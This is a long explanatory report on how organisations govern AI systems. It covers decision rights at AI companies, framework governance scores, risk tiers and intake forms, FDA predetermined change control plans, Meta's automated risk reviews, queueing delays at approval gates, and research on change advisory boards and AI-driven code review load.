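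Anthropic gives one officer more authority. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and decided whether to deploy it. They shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before deployment. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously, and Anthropic committed to providing a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic did not have a standing committee to challenge the two decision-makers, though it could ask for comments from inside and outside the company.

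Anthropic has since replaced that version. Announcing version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decision-making. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, is organised around a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has detailed provisions for outside experts to review those reports. Outside review adds independence, but it delays action if the company has to wait for the result.

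Google DeepMind's published structure is harder to follow. Stelling and colleagues found a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates to the company's safety framework, but could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee.

Banks have managed similar problems for longer because they use statistical models to set prices and decide on loans. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, expects the board to approve the policy and appoint one accountable individual to put it into practice. Independent validators challenge how staff build and use each model, and whoever approves the model has to make sure the bank acts on their findings. The approver can be a person or a body, so banks can use a model risk committee to meet the principles but don't have to.

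| Organisation | Recommends | Decides | Can veto or reverse | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Chief executive or designee, or the board by reversing a decision |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Staff, through written reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear; board and trust receive the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
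| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear; "corporate governance bodies" review the framework | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Unclear | Unclear |
| British bank | Independent validators | Person or body that approves models | Each bank decides | Each bank decides |

The table's last two columns have the most gaps. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was unclear who has the final decision or a veto at most of the companies they assessed. A company may have settled these questions internally without publishing the answers. An employee who sees a fault at night needs those answers, so a committee should check that its own table has no gaps.

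### How the published frameworks score on governance

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and scored vague wording such as "we may consider" lower than a firm promise. One researcher scored governance first, and two others checked the scores across companies.

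The median score for governance was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25% and Google DeepMind 12%, and Cohere came last with 7%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use. Of the four areas assessed, governance had the highest such score and the largest gap between that score and the median.

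In the detailed scores, ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But only G42 scored well for having a management committee dedicated to risk, and only Anthropic for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Seven companies scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging management. These scores suggest that most companies have described how they make a launch decision but said much less about who can object to it.

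These scores measure what companies have written down. A company can score badly despite good habits if its document is short, or score well while breaking its promises. According to the assessment, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The researchers also scored whether a process exists, not whether it works, so a committee that took three months to answer could score as highly as one that answered in a day. OpenAI received 90% for its advisory committee, even though the leadership can decide without it, but only 50% for challenging management.

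SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came second. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, not the current one.

### One owner or a committee

A committee can decide without consensus. OpenAI's chair can settle a disagreement alone, and other committees vote. The former chairman of the Space Force Association preferred a single named owner because consensus is slow, but FinCo, the financial institution in the MIT case study, sped up its decisions by delegating authority to a regional committee. Much of the gain from a single owner may therefore come from making the decision closer to the system, which a small committee can also do.

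His argument is stronger for emergencies. At Knight, nobody had the job of acting on the warning e-mails. One person with that job and a written instruction to disconnect the router might have saved most of the $460 million. A named owner also makes it easier to find out afterwards who decided what, since committee members can each say they relied on the others.

Schellman, the audit firm, objected that an executive who both adopts a system and answers for it can't be trusted to assess its risk. In the refund shop, the owner could misjudge the risk without being dishonest. Suppose the owner's bonus depends on how quickly customers get their money, while bad refunds come out of the finance department's budget. When a warning arrives, the owner sees that stopping the system would certainly cost them money, while any loss from carrying on is only possible and would fall on finance. Making the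 owner accountable for bad refunds as well would help, but not with harm to people outside the company, which may never affect the owner's budget.

The Bing tests give the objection some support, since the company that wanted to improve its product went ahead without the joint board. They also show that creating a committee doesn't ensure that anyone consults it. This is one case, and neither side has compared companies with single owners to companies that rely on committees.

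The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines the two positions. AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security asks those with the most capable models to assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risk goes to executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product.
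- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- Assurance that the whole arrangement works goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

The code presumes that a company that divides the work this way has met the requirement, and it allows smaller companies a simpler version for oversight. Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division lets the head of product decide quickly, while a colleague of equal rank who isn't responsible for selling the product monitors the same risk. The code doesn't require that colleague to have a veto, so each company must decide what happens when the two disagree.

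OpenAI's public answer to the code names the responsible legal entity and board, but not the executives who own or monitor the risk. It is a summary, and the full version that goes to the EU may contain more.

British banking rules reach a similar result with their accountable individual and independent validators. Both regimes make one person answerable for the risk and pair that person with someone who has a different job. At the refund shop, the owner could approve routine changes alone, while the head of fraud could refuse any change that raises the limit on automatic refunds. If they disagreed, the finance director would decide within four hours. The old limit would stay in force until then, so the owner would gain nothing by delaying.

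## Sorting AI uses and changes by risk

An owner can approve routine changes alone only if everyone agrees on which changes are routine. Organisations settle this in advance by sorting AI uses and changes into risk tiers, with the same depth of review for everything in a tier. At the refund shop, a tool that drafts product descriptions might need only its owner's approval, while a system that closes customers' accounts would go to the full committee.

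### The intake form

The owner completes a short intake form before a new use or change goes ahead. Fixed rules turn the answers into a tier without a meeting, and the tier determines whether the proposal needs one. The form should ask for facts that another person can check, such as how much the system can pay out without a person's agreement, which the payment settings will show. "How risky is this?" is a weaker question because an owner who wants approval can honestly answer "not very".

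Five criteria cover most of what a committee needs to know:

- **Reversibility.** Can the organisation fully undo a wrong decision, and how long would that take? The shop can still pay a customer whose refund it wrongly refused, but it will struggle to recover money from a fraudster.
- **Number of people affected.** The form should also ask whether they include children or others who may find it hard to complain.
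- **Rate of decisions.** The committee needs this figure to estimate the system's exposure.
- **Access to money or systems.** What can the system pay, send, change or delete without a person's agreement?
- **Legal status.** Some laws restrict a use however small it is. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally treats software that screens job applicants as high risk even if only ten people apply.

A committee might also ask how ambiguous a decision is, meaning how much sensible people would disagree about the right choice. MIT CISR, the research centre behind the FinCo case study, uses a matrix of risk and ambiguity to divide decisions between people and AI.

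The form also needs a rule for combining the answers. Averaging them is dangerous because several harmless answers can offset a serious one. Suppose the shop scores each answer from 1 to 4, and someone proposes a system to close the accounts of three suspected fraudsters a day. (All the shop's figures here are invented.) The system scores 1 for the number of people affected and 1 for speed, because it affects few people and works slowly. It scores 2 for access and 2 for legal status, but 4 for reversibility, because customers permanently lose their store credit. The average is 2, the same as for a modest change to the refund system's instructions. If the highest score sets the tier instead, the proposal goes to the committee.

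That rule can send too much to the committee. If each of the five questions put a tenth of proposals in the top tier, and the answers were unrelated, 41% of proposals would end up there. The real share would probably be lower, because a system that is dangerous in one way is often dangerous in others. Even so, the committee should reserve the top score for cases it wants to see.

The shop's tiers might look like this:

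| Tier | Example | Reviewer | Deadline | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that drafts product descriptions for an employee to edit | The system's owner | Same day | Completed form |
| Medium | New instructions for judging photographs of damaged goods | One member of the review team | 2 working days | Form, results on 2,000 past requests, a way to restore the old version |
| High | A higher limit on automatic refunds | The owner and the head of fraud | 5 working days | As for medium, plus a trial on 1% of requests, an estimate of exposure and a tested way to stop the system |
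| Severe | A system that closes customers' accounts | The AI governance committee | Next monthly meeting | As for high, plus legal advice and tests by someone outside the owner's department |

The shop can delay the account-closing system for a month because it isn't running yet, so the shop would lose only a month of its benefits.

A change can belong in a different tier from the system it affects. Correcting the shop's telephone number in a refund e-mail is a low-tier change, even though the refund system handles a lot of money. But a short edit can still be risky, because a few new words in an AI system's instructions can alter thousands of decisions. The shop should therefore test a change on past requests before treating it as minor.

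### What MIT CISR found

Risk tiers save time only if the lower tiers get a lighter review. FinCo already sorted proposals by risk when its low-risk prototype waited six months for approval. High-risk proposals went to the corporate committee and all others to regional committees, but even a low-risk proposal had to wait for a scheduled meeting (Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026, *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*). Employees also needed approval from the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, an internal AI tool that already blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information. Frustrated teams went back to using unapproved tools.

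Another highly regulated organisation in the study had its committee review only high-risk projects. Teams with medium-risk projects used self-service platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk projects went ahead with approved tools. Each project's route depended on a simple intake form that staff could review without a meeting.

This evidence is thin. The study relies mainly on the 17 interviews at FinCo. It describes the organisation with three tiers in a short anonymous example, and doesn't compare that organisation's decision times before and after it introduced the tiers.

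The study also doesn't support the claim in State of AI's summary that FinCo made decisions 50% faster after delegating authority to a regional committee. The regional committees were part of the arrangement that stalled, and the study gives no decision times from after FinCo's board ordered a redesign. The figure seems to come from an earlier work by van der Meulen. *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale* (2023) used a 2022 survey of 342 organisational leaders and found that replacing detailed policies with a few general principles halved the average time for complex or high-stakes decisions.

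That survey didn't study AI risk tiers, which should mainly speed up low-risk decisions. It also compared different organisations at one time, so the faster ones may have had other advantages. Lighter rules could plausibly speed up decisions, but an organisation that adopts tiers will have to measure its own gain.

van der Meulen and colleagues suggest some signs to watch for. If decisions take longer and more staff use unapproved tools, the reviews are probably too heavy. If incidents increase or records have gaps, they are probably too light.

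### Pre-approved changes

A pre-approved change may go ahead without a new review because it stays within limits approved earlier. Reviewers examine a type of change once, and developers then test each change of that type against the limits.

The refund shop's committee could pre-approve new instructions for the refund system under four conditions. The limit on automatic refunds must stay the same. When tested on 2,000 past requests, the new version must not raise total payouts by more than 5%. Developers must be able to restore the old version within five minutes, and they must record the change and its test results. A change that meets all four conditions can go live the same day without adding to the review team's queue. Any other change goes through the intake form.

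IT departments use a similar idea called the "standard change", a low-risk, well-documented change that staff may make without fresh approval. Such a change usually repeats a procedure with a known result. Retraining an AI model can make it behave in new ways, so every AI change needs a test.

### The FDA's plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a formal process for pre-approving changes to AI devices. A maker normally needs new permission before it significantly changes a device. This rule suits a metal implant better than AI software, which its maker may want to retrain several times a year.

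Under a predetermined change control plan, a device's maker describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA can authorise them together with the device, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose, for example, that a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of a radiologist's list. The software finds 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 8% of patients without one.

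In the first part, the company describes each change it plans to make. For example, it might retrain the software on X-rays from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, and make the software work with another brand of X-ray machine. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so a promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague.

The second part explains how the company will collect new data, retrain the software, measure its performance and release each update to hospitals. The company also has to set the pass mark in advance. For example, it might promise that a new version, tested on 3,000 X-rays not used to develop it, will still find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag fewer than 8% of other patients.

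In the third part, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, retraining on X-rays from new hospitals might reduce false alarms overall but make the software worse at reading children's X-rays. The company would need to explain how its tests would reveal this.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can retrain the software, run the promised tests and release a version that passes them, all without a new submission. If the new version finds only 88% of collapsed lungs, the company can't release it under the plan, even if it produces far fewer false alarms and the company thinks hospitals would prefer it.

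The plan doesn't cover changes to the device's intended use. The company couldn't use the plan to add pneumonia detection, or to let the software diagnose patients without a radiologist. The plan also doesn't cover changes the company didn't list, or listed changes it tests differently than planned. For any change outside the plan, the company has to follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. The guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers decide, according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq.

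The plan takes more work at the start, because the maker has to design tests for software that doesn't exist yet and the FDA has to judge whether those tests are good enough. In return, patients get improvements sooner. But the FDA doesn't check each result before release, so patients depend on the maker to run the tests properly. Setting the pass mark in advance helps, since the maker can't lower it after a disappointing result. An AI governance committee that copies the plan should also set pass marks in advance, and should occasionally rerun a developer's tests.

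### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has used tiering to automate most of its product risk reviews. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of them. Until then, people had conducted almost all the reviews, and product teams needed their approval to release updates to billions of users.

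Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. The team then usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met these requirements.

People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to have one, according to the internal documents. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents also showed it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the EU were to stay with Meta's European headquarters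 in Ireland.

Several current and former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create more risk, and an employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more positive, saying that a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use more AI, but that people must check it.

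Meta replied that it audits the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR had mischaracterised the plan and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, the system applies them, and a person assesses any issue that the system flags or the rules don't cover. He confirmed that teams would complete a questionnaire and receive an instant decision.

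Sherman describes something close to a pre-approved change, where people exercise judgement when they write the rules. Krieger's objection still applies, because the system can only act on the information it has. If a team doesn't mention in the questionnaire that a new feature shows a child's location to strangers, the system may never apply the rule about children's locations.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products with "high or novel risk". Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, said in a memo that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable, so Meta needed fewer people in some areas (quoted in Molla, *Meta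 says it's replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*).

The cuts seem to have affected the teams that handle Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta paid $5 billion under the settlement and must have its privacy controls independently audited every other year until 2039.

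*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that by March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most cases and experts were checking its accuracy. The system also scans product proposals and looks for problems while developers write the code. Checking code at that stage may partly answer Krieger's objection, since code can reveal what a feature does even if the questionnaire leaves it out.

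Protti writes that the product reviews are now faster and more accurate, but gives no error rates or audit results. Claims about Meta's content moderation, a separate process that decides which posts to remove, don't show whether the product reviews work either. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta said its newer AI systems made 13% fewer moderation mistakes than people, while employees complained that AI moderation often missed nuance.

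The audits are important in this arrangement, and they take a lot of work. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Even if the total were only 20,000, automating 90% of them would give auditors about 350 automated reviews a week to sample from. An audit after launch can only help Meta detect a fault sooner, so it suits products that Meta can withdraw quickly and whose effects it can undo.

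### Owners who understate the risk

When a system's risk tier depends on its owner's answers, the owner can choose the tier, usually without lying. For example, the owner can count only the customers expected in the first month, or describe a payment as reversible because the bank has a form for recalling it.

Whole companies may do this too. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and likelihood of scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram, according to ČT24's *Meta podle Bruselu nebrání uživatele před podvodnými reklamami*. According to Infokava's *ЄС звинуватив Meta в тому, що Facebook та Instagram не захищають людей*, Meta had acknowledged the risk in four annual reports that hardly changed from year to year, but it firmly rejects the finding. The case concerns company-wide assessments under EU law, not the automated product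 reviews.

The main remedy is to recheck a random sample of low-tier cases. Suppose the refund shop puts 200 proposals a year in its low tier and 10 of them belong in a higher tier. If someone from outside the owners' departments rechecks 20 proposals, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 is about 66%. Rechecking 50 raises it to about 95%. When the reviewer finds a mistake, they should look at that owner's other forms, because the owner was probably too optimistic in those too. An owner who repeatedly understates the risk can lose the right to approve low-tier proposals.

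The sample should also include some high-tier cases, because owners may overstate a risk to protect themselves, and each unnecessary review takes time from a proposal that needs it. Anyone on the review team should be able to move a proposal up a tier immediately, but moving it down should require the agreement of someone who doesn't want it launched.

### Large changes split into small ones

A developer can avoid a review by splitting a large change into smaller ones that each stay within the limit. The refund shop's pre-approval allows a change to raise payouts by up to 5%. At two changes a week, developers could make eight in a month. If each raised payouts by 5%, all eight would pass their tests, but total payouts would rise by 48%.

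Developers may do this without meaning to avoid review. Small changes are easier to test and undo, so good engineers often prefer them, and banning them would make the system less safe. The shop can instead compare each new version with the last one that a person reviewed, so that the 5% threshold applies to the combined effect of all changes since then. If each change raised payouts by 1%, developers could make four changes over about two weeks before the next one needed a review.

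Tracking a single measure won't reveal every large change that has been split into smaller ones. A team might connect the refund system to customers' purchase histories one week and let it write to their accounts the next, and neither step would look serious alone. Teams should therefore state on the form what larger project a change belongs to, and a reviewer should regularly read all of a system's recent changes together. An owner can also divide one system into several tools that each affect few people. The shop can account for this by counting everyone the whole process affects.

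### Approved tools that drift into new uses

A system can move into a higher tier without any change to its software. Suppose the refund system gives each customer a fraud score, which the shop approved only for refunds. Six months later, the marketing department starts using the score to decide who receives discounts, and the telephone team uses it to decide whose call to answer first. Nobody fills in a form, because the system itself hasn't changed. A customer with an undeserved bad score now gets worse treatment on refunds, discounts and calls, although the shop tested the score only for refunds.

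The remedy is to review what the system actually does. A reviewer can compare the original form with the system's logs to see which departments use it, how often, and what they do with the results. One healthcare organisation studied by van der Meulen and colleagues placed software in front of its language models to log every interaction automatically, which would make this comparison much easier. The logs may not show what happens to a score after it leaves the system, so the reviewer should also ask the people who use the scores.

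The organisation with three tiers periodically rechecks whether its projects' risk has changed. If the shop did this once a year, a new use would go unnoticed for six months on average. It could shorten that delay by also requiring a review whenever a new department gains access, the number of requests doubles, or the supplier replaces the model or adds a feature.

The shop can prevent some of this drift by granting access to the scores for one purpose at a time, much as the FDA ties a change control plan to a device's intended use. Marketing would then have to complete an intake form before receiving any scores, and the review team could test how the scores affected discounts before a customer missed out on one.

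## Running an approval gate without a long queue

An approval gate is a point that a system or change may not pass until a named person, group or test has cleared it. Each intake form that calls for a review adds a case for the reviewers. A case can wait weeks at a gate for a one-hour review, partly because committees meet on fixed dates and partly because other cases are ahead of it.

### Two sources of delay

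When a committee meets at fixed intervals, each proposal waits half an interval on average, since it is equally likely to be ready at any time between meetings. The average wait is three and a half days for weekly meetings, about 15 days for monthly ones, and about six weeks for quarterly ones. If members want the papers a week in advance, each case waits another week.

The delay from the queue depends on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. In the simplest model, which mathematicians call the M/M/1 queue:

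average time per case = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If capacity and arrivals are in cases per month, the answer is in months and includes the time the review takes. The table applies the formula to a team that can review 20 cases a month.

| New cases a month | Average time per case | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 days | 1 |
| 15 | 6 days | 3 |
| 18 | 15 days | 9 |
| 19 | 1 month | 19 |

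If a team can review 20 cases a month, an increase from 18 to 19 new cases a month doubles the average time from submission to decision. Cases arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't use idle hours in a quiet week to review cases that arrive later, so backlogs form. With 10 new cases a month the team soon clears a backlog, but with 19 it can work off only one old case a month.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random, that the team takes them one at a time in order, and that nobody withdraws a case. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took the same time, the average at 18 cases a month would fall from 15 days to about 8. The average would rise if developers all submitted their changes just before a holiday.

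The formula also gives a long-run average. A team that starts with no backlog and receives 18 or 19 cases a month may take more than a year to reach it. A committee can therefore overload its reviewers for months before anyone notices. If arrivals exceed capacity, there is no such average. At 22 cases a month, the backlog grows by two cases every month until arrivals fall or capacity rises.

Because the two delays have different causes, more frequent meetings don't shorten the review team's queue. Suppose the refund shop's review team receives 18 cases a month, and each case spends 15 days with the team and another 15 waiting for the monthly committee. (The shop's figures in this section are invented too.) Weekly meetings would cut the total from 30 days to about 18. Keeping the monthly meeting but sending the review team three fewer cases a month would cut it to 21. With both changes, a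 case would take less than 10 days.

Risk tiers and pre-approved changes are the main ways to reduce the number of cases, but repeat reviews matter too. With 16 new cases a month, each would take about a week. If a quarter came back for a second review because the form was incomplete or a test had failed, the team would have 20 cases a month and no spare capacity. Software that rejects incomplete forms and runs the standard tests before a reviewer opens the case would prevent most of these repeat reviews.

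A small increase in capacity helps most when the team is nearly full. If 19 cases arrive each month, raising capacity from 20 to 22 cuts the time per case from a month to 10 days. Sharing work can help as much. If two reviewers can each handle 10 cases a month and each receive 9, a case takes a month with separate queues but only about half a month with a shared one. Sharing works only if each reviewer can do the other's job, and a lawyer can't usually stand in for a security specialist.

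Managers may object to paying for reviewers who are idle a quarter of the time. The reviewers can use that time to recheck a sample of low-tier cases, and put this work aside when the queue grows.

### How much review is worth the wait

A longer review finds more faults, but it also delays sound changes. A committee can decide how long to review a change by weighing the harm that another day of review would prevent against what would be lost by waiting.

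Suppose the shop's developers have written new instructions for the refund system that would save £150 a day. The new version has a 10% chance of containing the fault from the earlier example, which costs £1,440 an hour and would take the shop five hours to stop. The fault would therefore cost £7,200, so the expected loss without review is £720. Suppose also that each day of review finds half of the remaining faults.

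| Day of review | Expected harm prevented | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First | £360 | £150 |
| Second | £180 | £150 |
| Third | £90 | £150 |

The shop should review the change for two days and then launch it. Holding it for the monthly committee would cost £2,250 on average, three times as much as even a perfect review could save.

How long a review should take depends on the queue. If another change of the same value is waiting for the same reviewer, each day of review delays both and costs £300, so only the first day is worthwhile. A long queue therefore makes it sensible to review each case less thoroughly, and the money lost this way is a good argument for hiring another reviewer.

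The value of review also depends on how fast the shop can stop a fault. If it could stop the faulty version within an hour, the expected loss would be £144. The first day of review would then prevent £72 of harm but cost £150, so the shop would do better to launch straight after its automated tests. A quick stop can replace some of the review, but only where the shop can put right any harm done before the stop.

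The shop can estimate the chance of a fault from the share of past changes it had to withdraw. A rough estimate is often enough. If the chance were 20% instead of 10%, every figure for harm prevented would double, but the shop should review for only one more day, three instead of two.

The comparison is misleading when one group gains from speed and another is harmed. A customer wrongly labelled a fraudster gets nothing from the shop's £150 a day. For changes that could cause such harm, the committee should first set a minimum depth of review, then use the comparison only to decide whether to go beyond it. Waiting can also harm customers, because a fault stays in place while its repair is under review.

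### When nobody decides in time

A deadline protects the owner of a proposal only if the charter also sets a default for when nobody has decided by then. At an approval gate, that default is either to let the change go live or to keep it out.

If a change goes live when the reviewer doesn't respond in time, a slow reviewer can't hold up the owner, but a dangerous change can go live without review. Blocking the change until the reviewer responds is safer for customers, but it lets a reviewer refuse any change without giving a reason, by ignoring it.

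A team that usually meets its deadline in quiet months can miss it in most cases when it is busy. Under the queue model, a team that can review 20 cases a month would miss a seven-day deadline in about 10% of cases if it received 10 a month, 63% if it received 18, and 79% if it received 19.

Approving changes automatically when the review deadline passes can hide an overload. Unreviewed changes leave the queue, so the remaining cases move faster and the average time per case looks healthy. The committee should count cases approved by deadline separately from those approved by a reviewer. If the first number rises, the gate is failing, even if nobody is complaining about delays.

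The best default depends mainly on whether the organisation can undo the change. The shop could let a new wording for refund e-mails go live if no reviewer responds within two days, since it can restore the old wording in minutes. A higher limit on automatic refunds should not take effect until someone approves it. If no one has responded after three of the five days, the tracking software should pass the proposal to a deputy, so that one absent reviewer doesn't use up the whole deadline.

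A system that is already running needs a different default. If the refund system's yearly approval expired, switching the system off would leave honest customers without their money. The shop could instead keep it running with a lower limit on automatic refunds, which would give the owner a reason to press for a decision.

Reviewers can also avoid a deadline by asking questions. The clock may reasonably pause while the owner prepares an answer, but it should not restart from zero, and reviewers should send all their questions together.

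### Research on outside approval boards

Many IT departments have a change advisory board, a group of managers and technical staff who review changes to software and equipment before they go live. These boards do similar work to AI governance committees, and researchers have studied the boards more.

The best-known evidence on change approval comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software. The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, drew on the programme's surveys from 2014 to 2017. In those surveys, organisations where an outside manager or board approved changes took longer to deliver them, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, according to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* by Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes. The share of changes that failed was unrelated to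 outside approval.

DORA reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with slower delivery, and DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. It also found support for an explanation of why heavy approval might increase risk. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail because they affect more of the system at once.

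DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change as the developer submits it, with automated tests to catch faults early. This review can satisfy regulations, which often require someone other than the author to approve a change. DORA would keep the board to coordinate teams, improve the process and decide business questions, such as whether an earlier launch justifies a greater risk. DORA also found that organisations perform better when staff clearly understand how to get a change approved, which is much easier to arrange than a new process.

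These findings are correlations, so they can't prove that outside boards are useless. Some organisations set up a board after a series of failures, as Octopus Deploy notes. If unreliable organisations are more likely to have boards, and boards prevent some failures, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation. The surveys also count a change as failed when it breaks or degrades a service. A board that stopped a company from screening job applicants with unfair software would prevent serious harm without lowering the company's failure rate.

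*The New Change Management*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, found that effective change management was strongly correlated with services being available when users needed them. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not correlated with availability, business results or failure rates.

In *Implementing technology change*, the FCA analysed questionnaires and the records of more than a million changes that a sample of British financial firms made in 2019. Firms classed nearly 68,000 of these as major, and 3.8% of the major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Boards were one of the main controls on major changes, yet they approved more than 90% of those they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

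Major changes are more complex and firms often can't split them up, so the high failure rate doesn't show that the boards did harm. A board with a high approval rate isn't necessarily idle, since teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. But a board that never refuses anything should at least be able to point to changes it improved or postponed. The FCA suggests that many boards mostly coordinate changes without really testing them.

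Other results from the FCA support parts of both positions. Firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer problems, which fits DORA's point about large batches. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also had fewer problems than firms with newer ones. Older arrangements may work better because people have learned to use them, or well-run firms may reorganise less often.

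The firms also made more than 33,000 emergency changes, speeding up some of the usual checks, and only 1.5% caused a new incident. The true rate may be higher, because firms already had an incident open for the problem they were fixing. Still, the result suggests that a short review by people who know the system can be adequate. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough to handle emergencies too.

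Based on this research, an AI governance committee should not approve routine changes itself. The evidence is less relevant to deciding whether to introduce a system, which needs lawyers and people who understand the customers as well as programmers.

### Review capacity when AI writes the code

AI coding tools increase the number of changes that arrive at a gate without adding reviewers. DORA's 2025 report put their adoption at 90%. If they tripled the output of the refund shop's developers from 8 changes a month to 24, a team that can review 20 a month would go from taking two and a half days per change to falling four changes further behind every month.

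*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through such an increase. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and allowed for changes in the output of colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

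| Measure | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer roughly doubled. In the main estimate, AI itself accounted for an increase of about 46%, but this figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

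The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The totals and the shares in the table together imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. That is only slightly more than the increase in reviewers, so each reviewer did about as much careful work as before. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these as before.

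Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to merging or closure. This threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, the same threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped careful review. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

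This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an already merged change fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a repair than a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. If a change made the refund system treat one group of customers unfairly, developers might not undo it for months.

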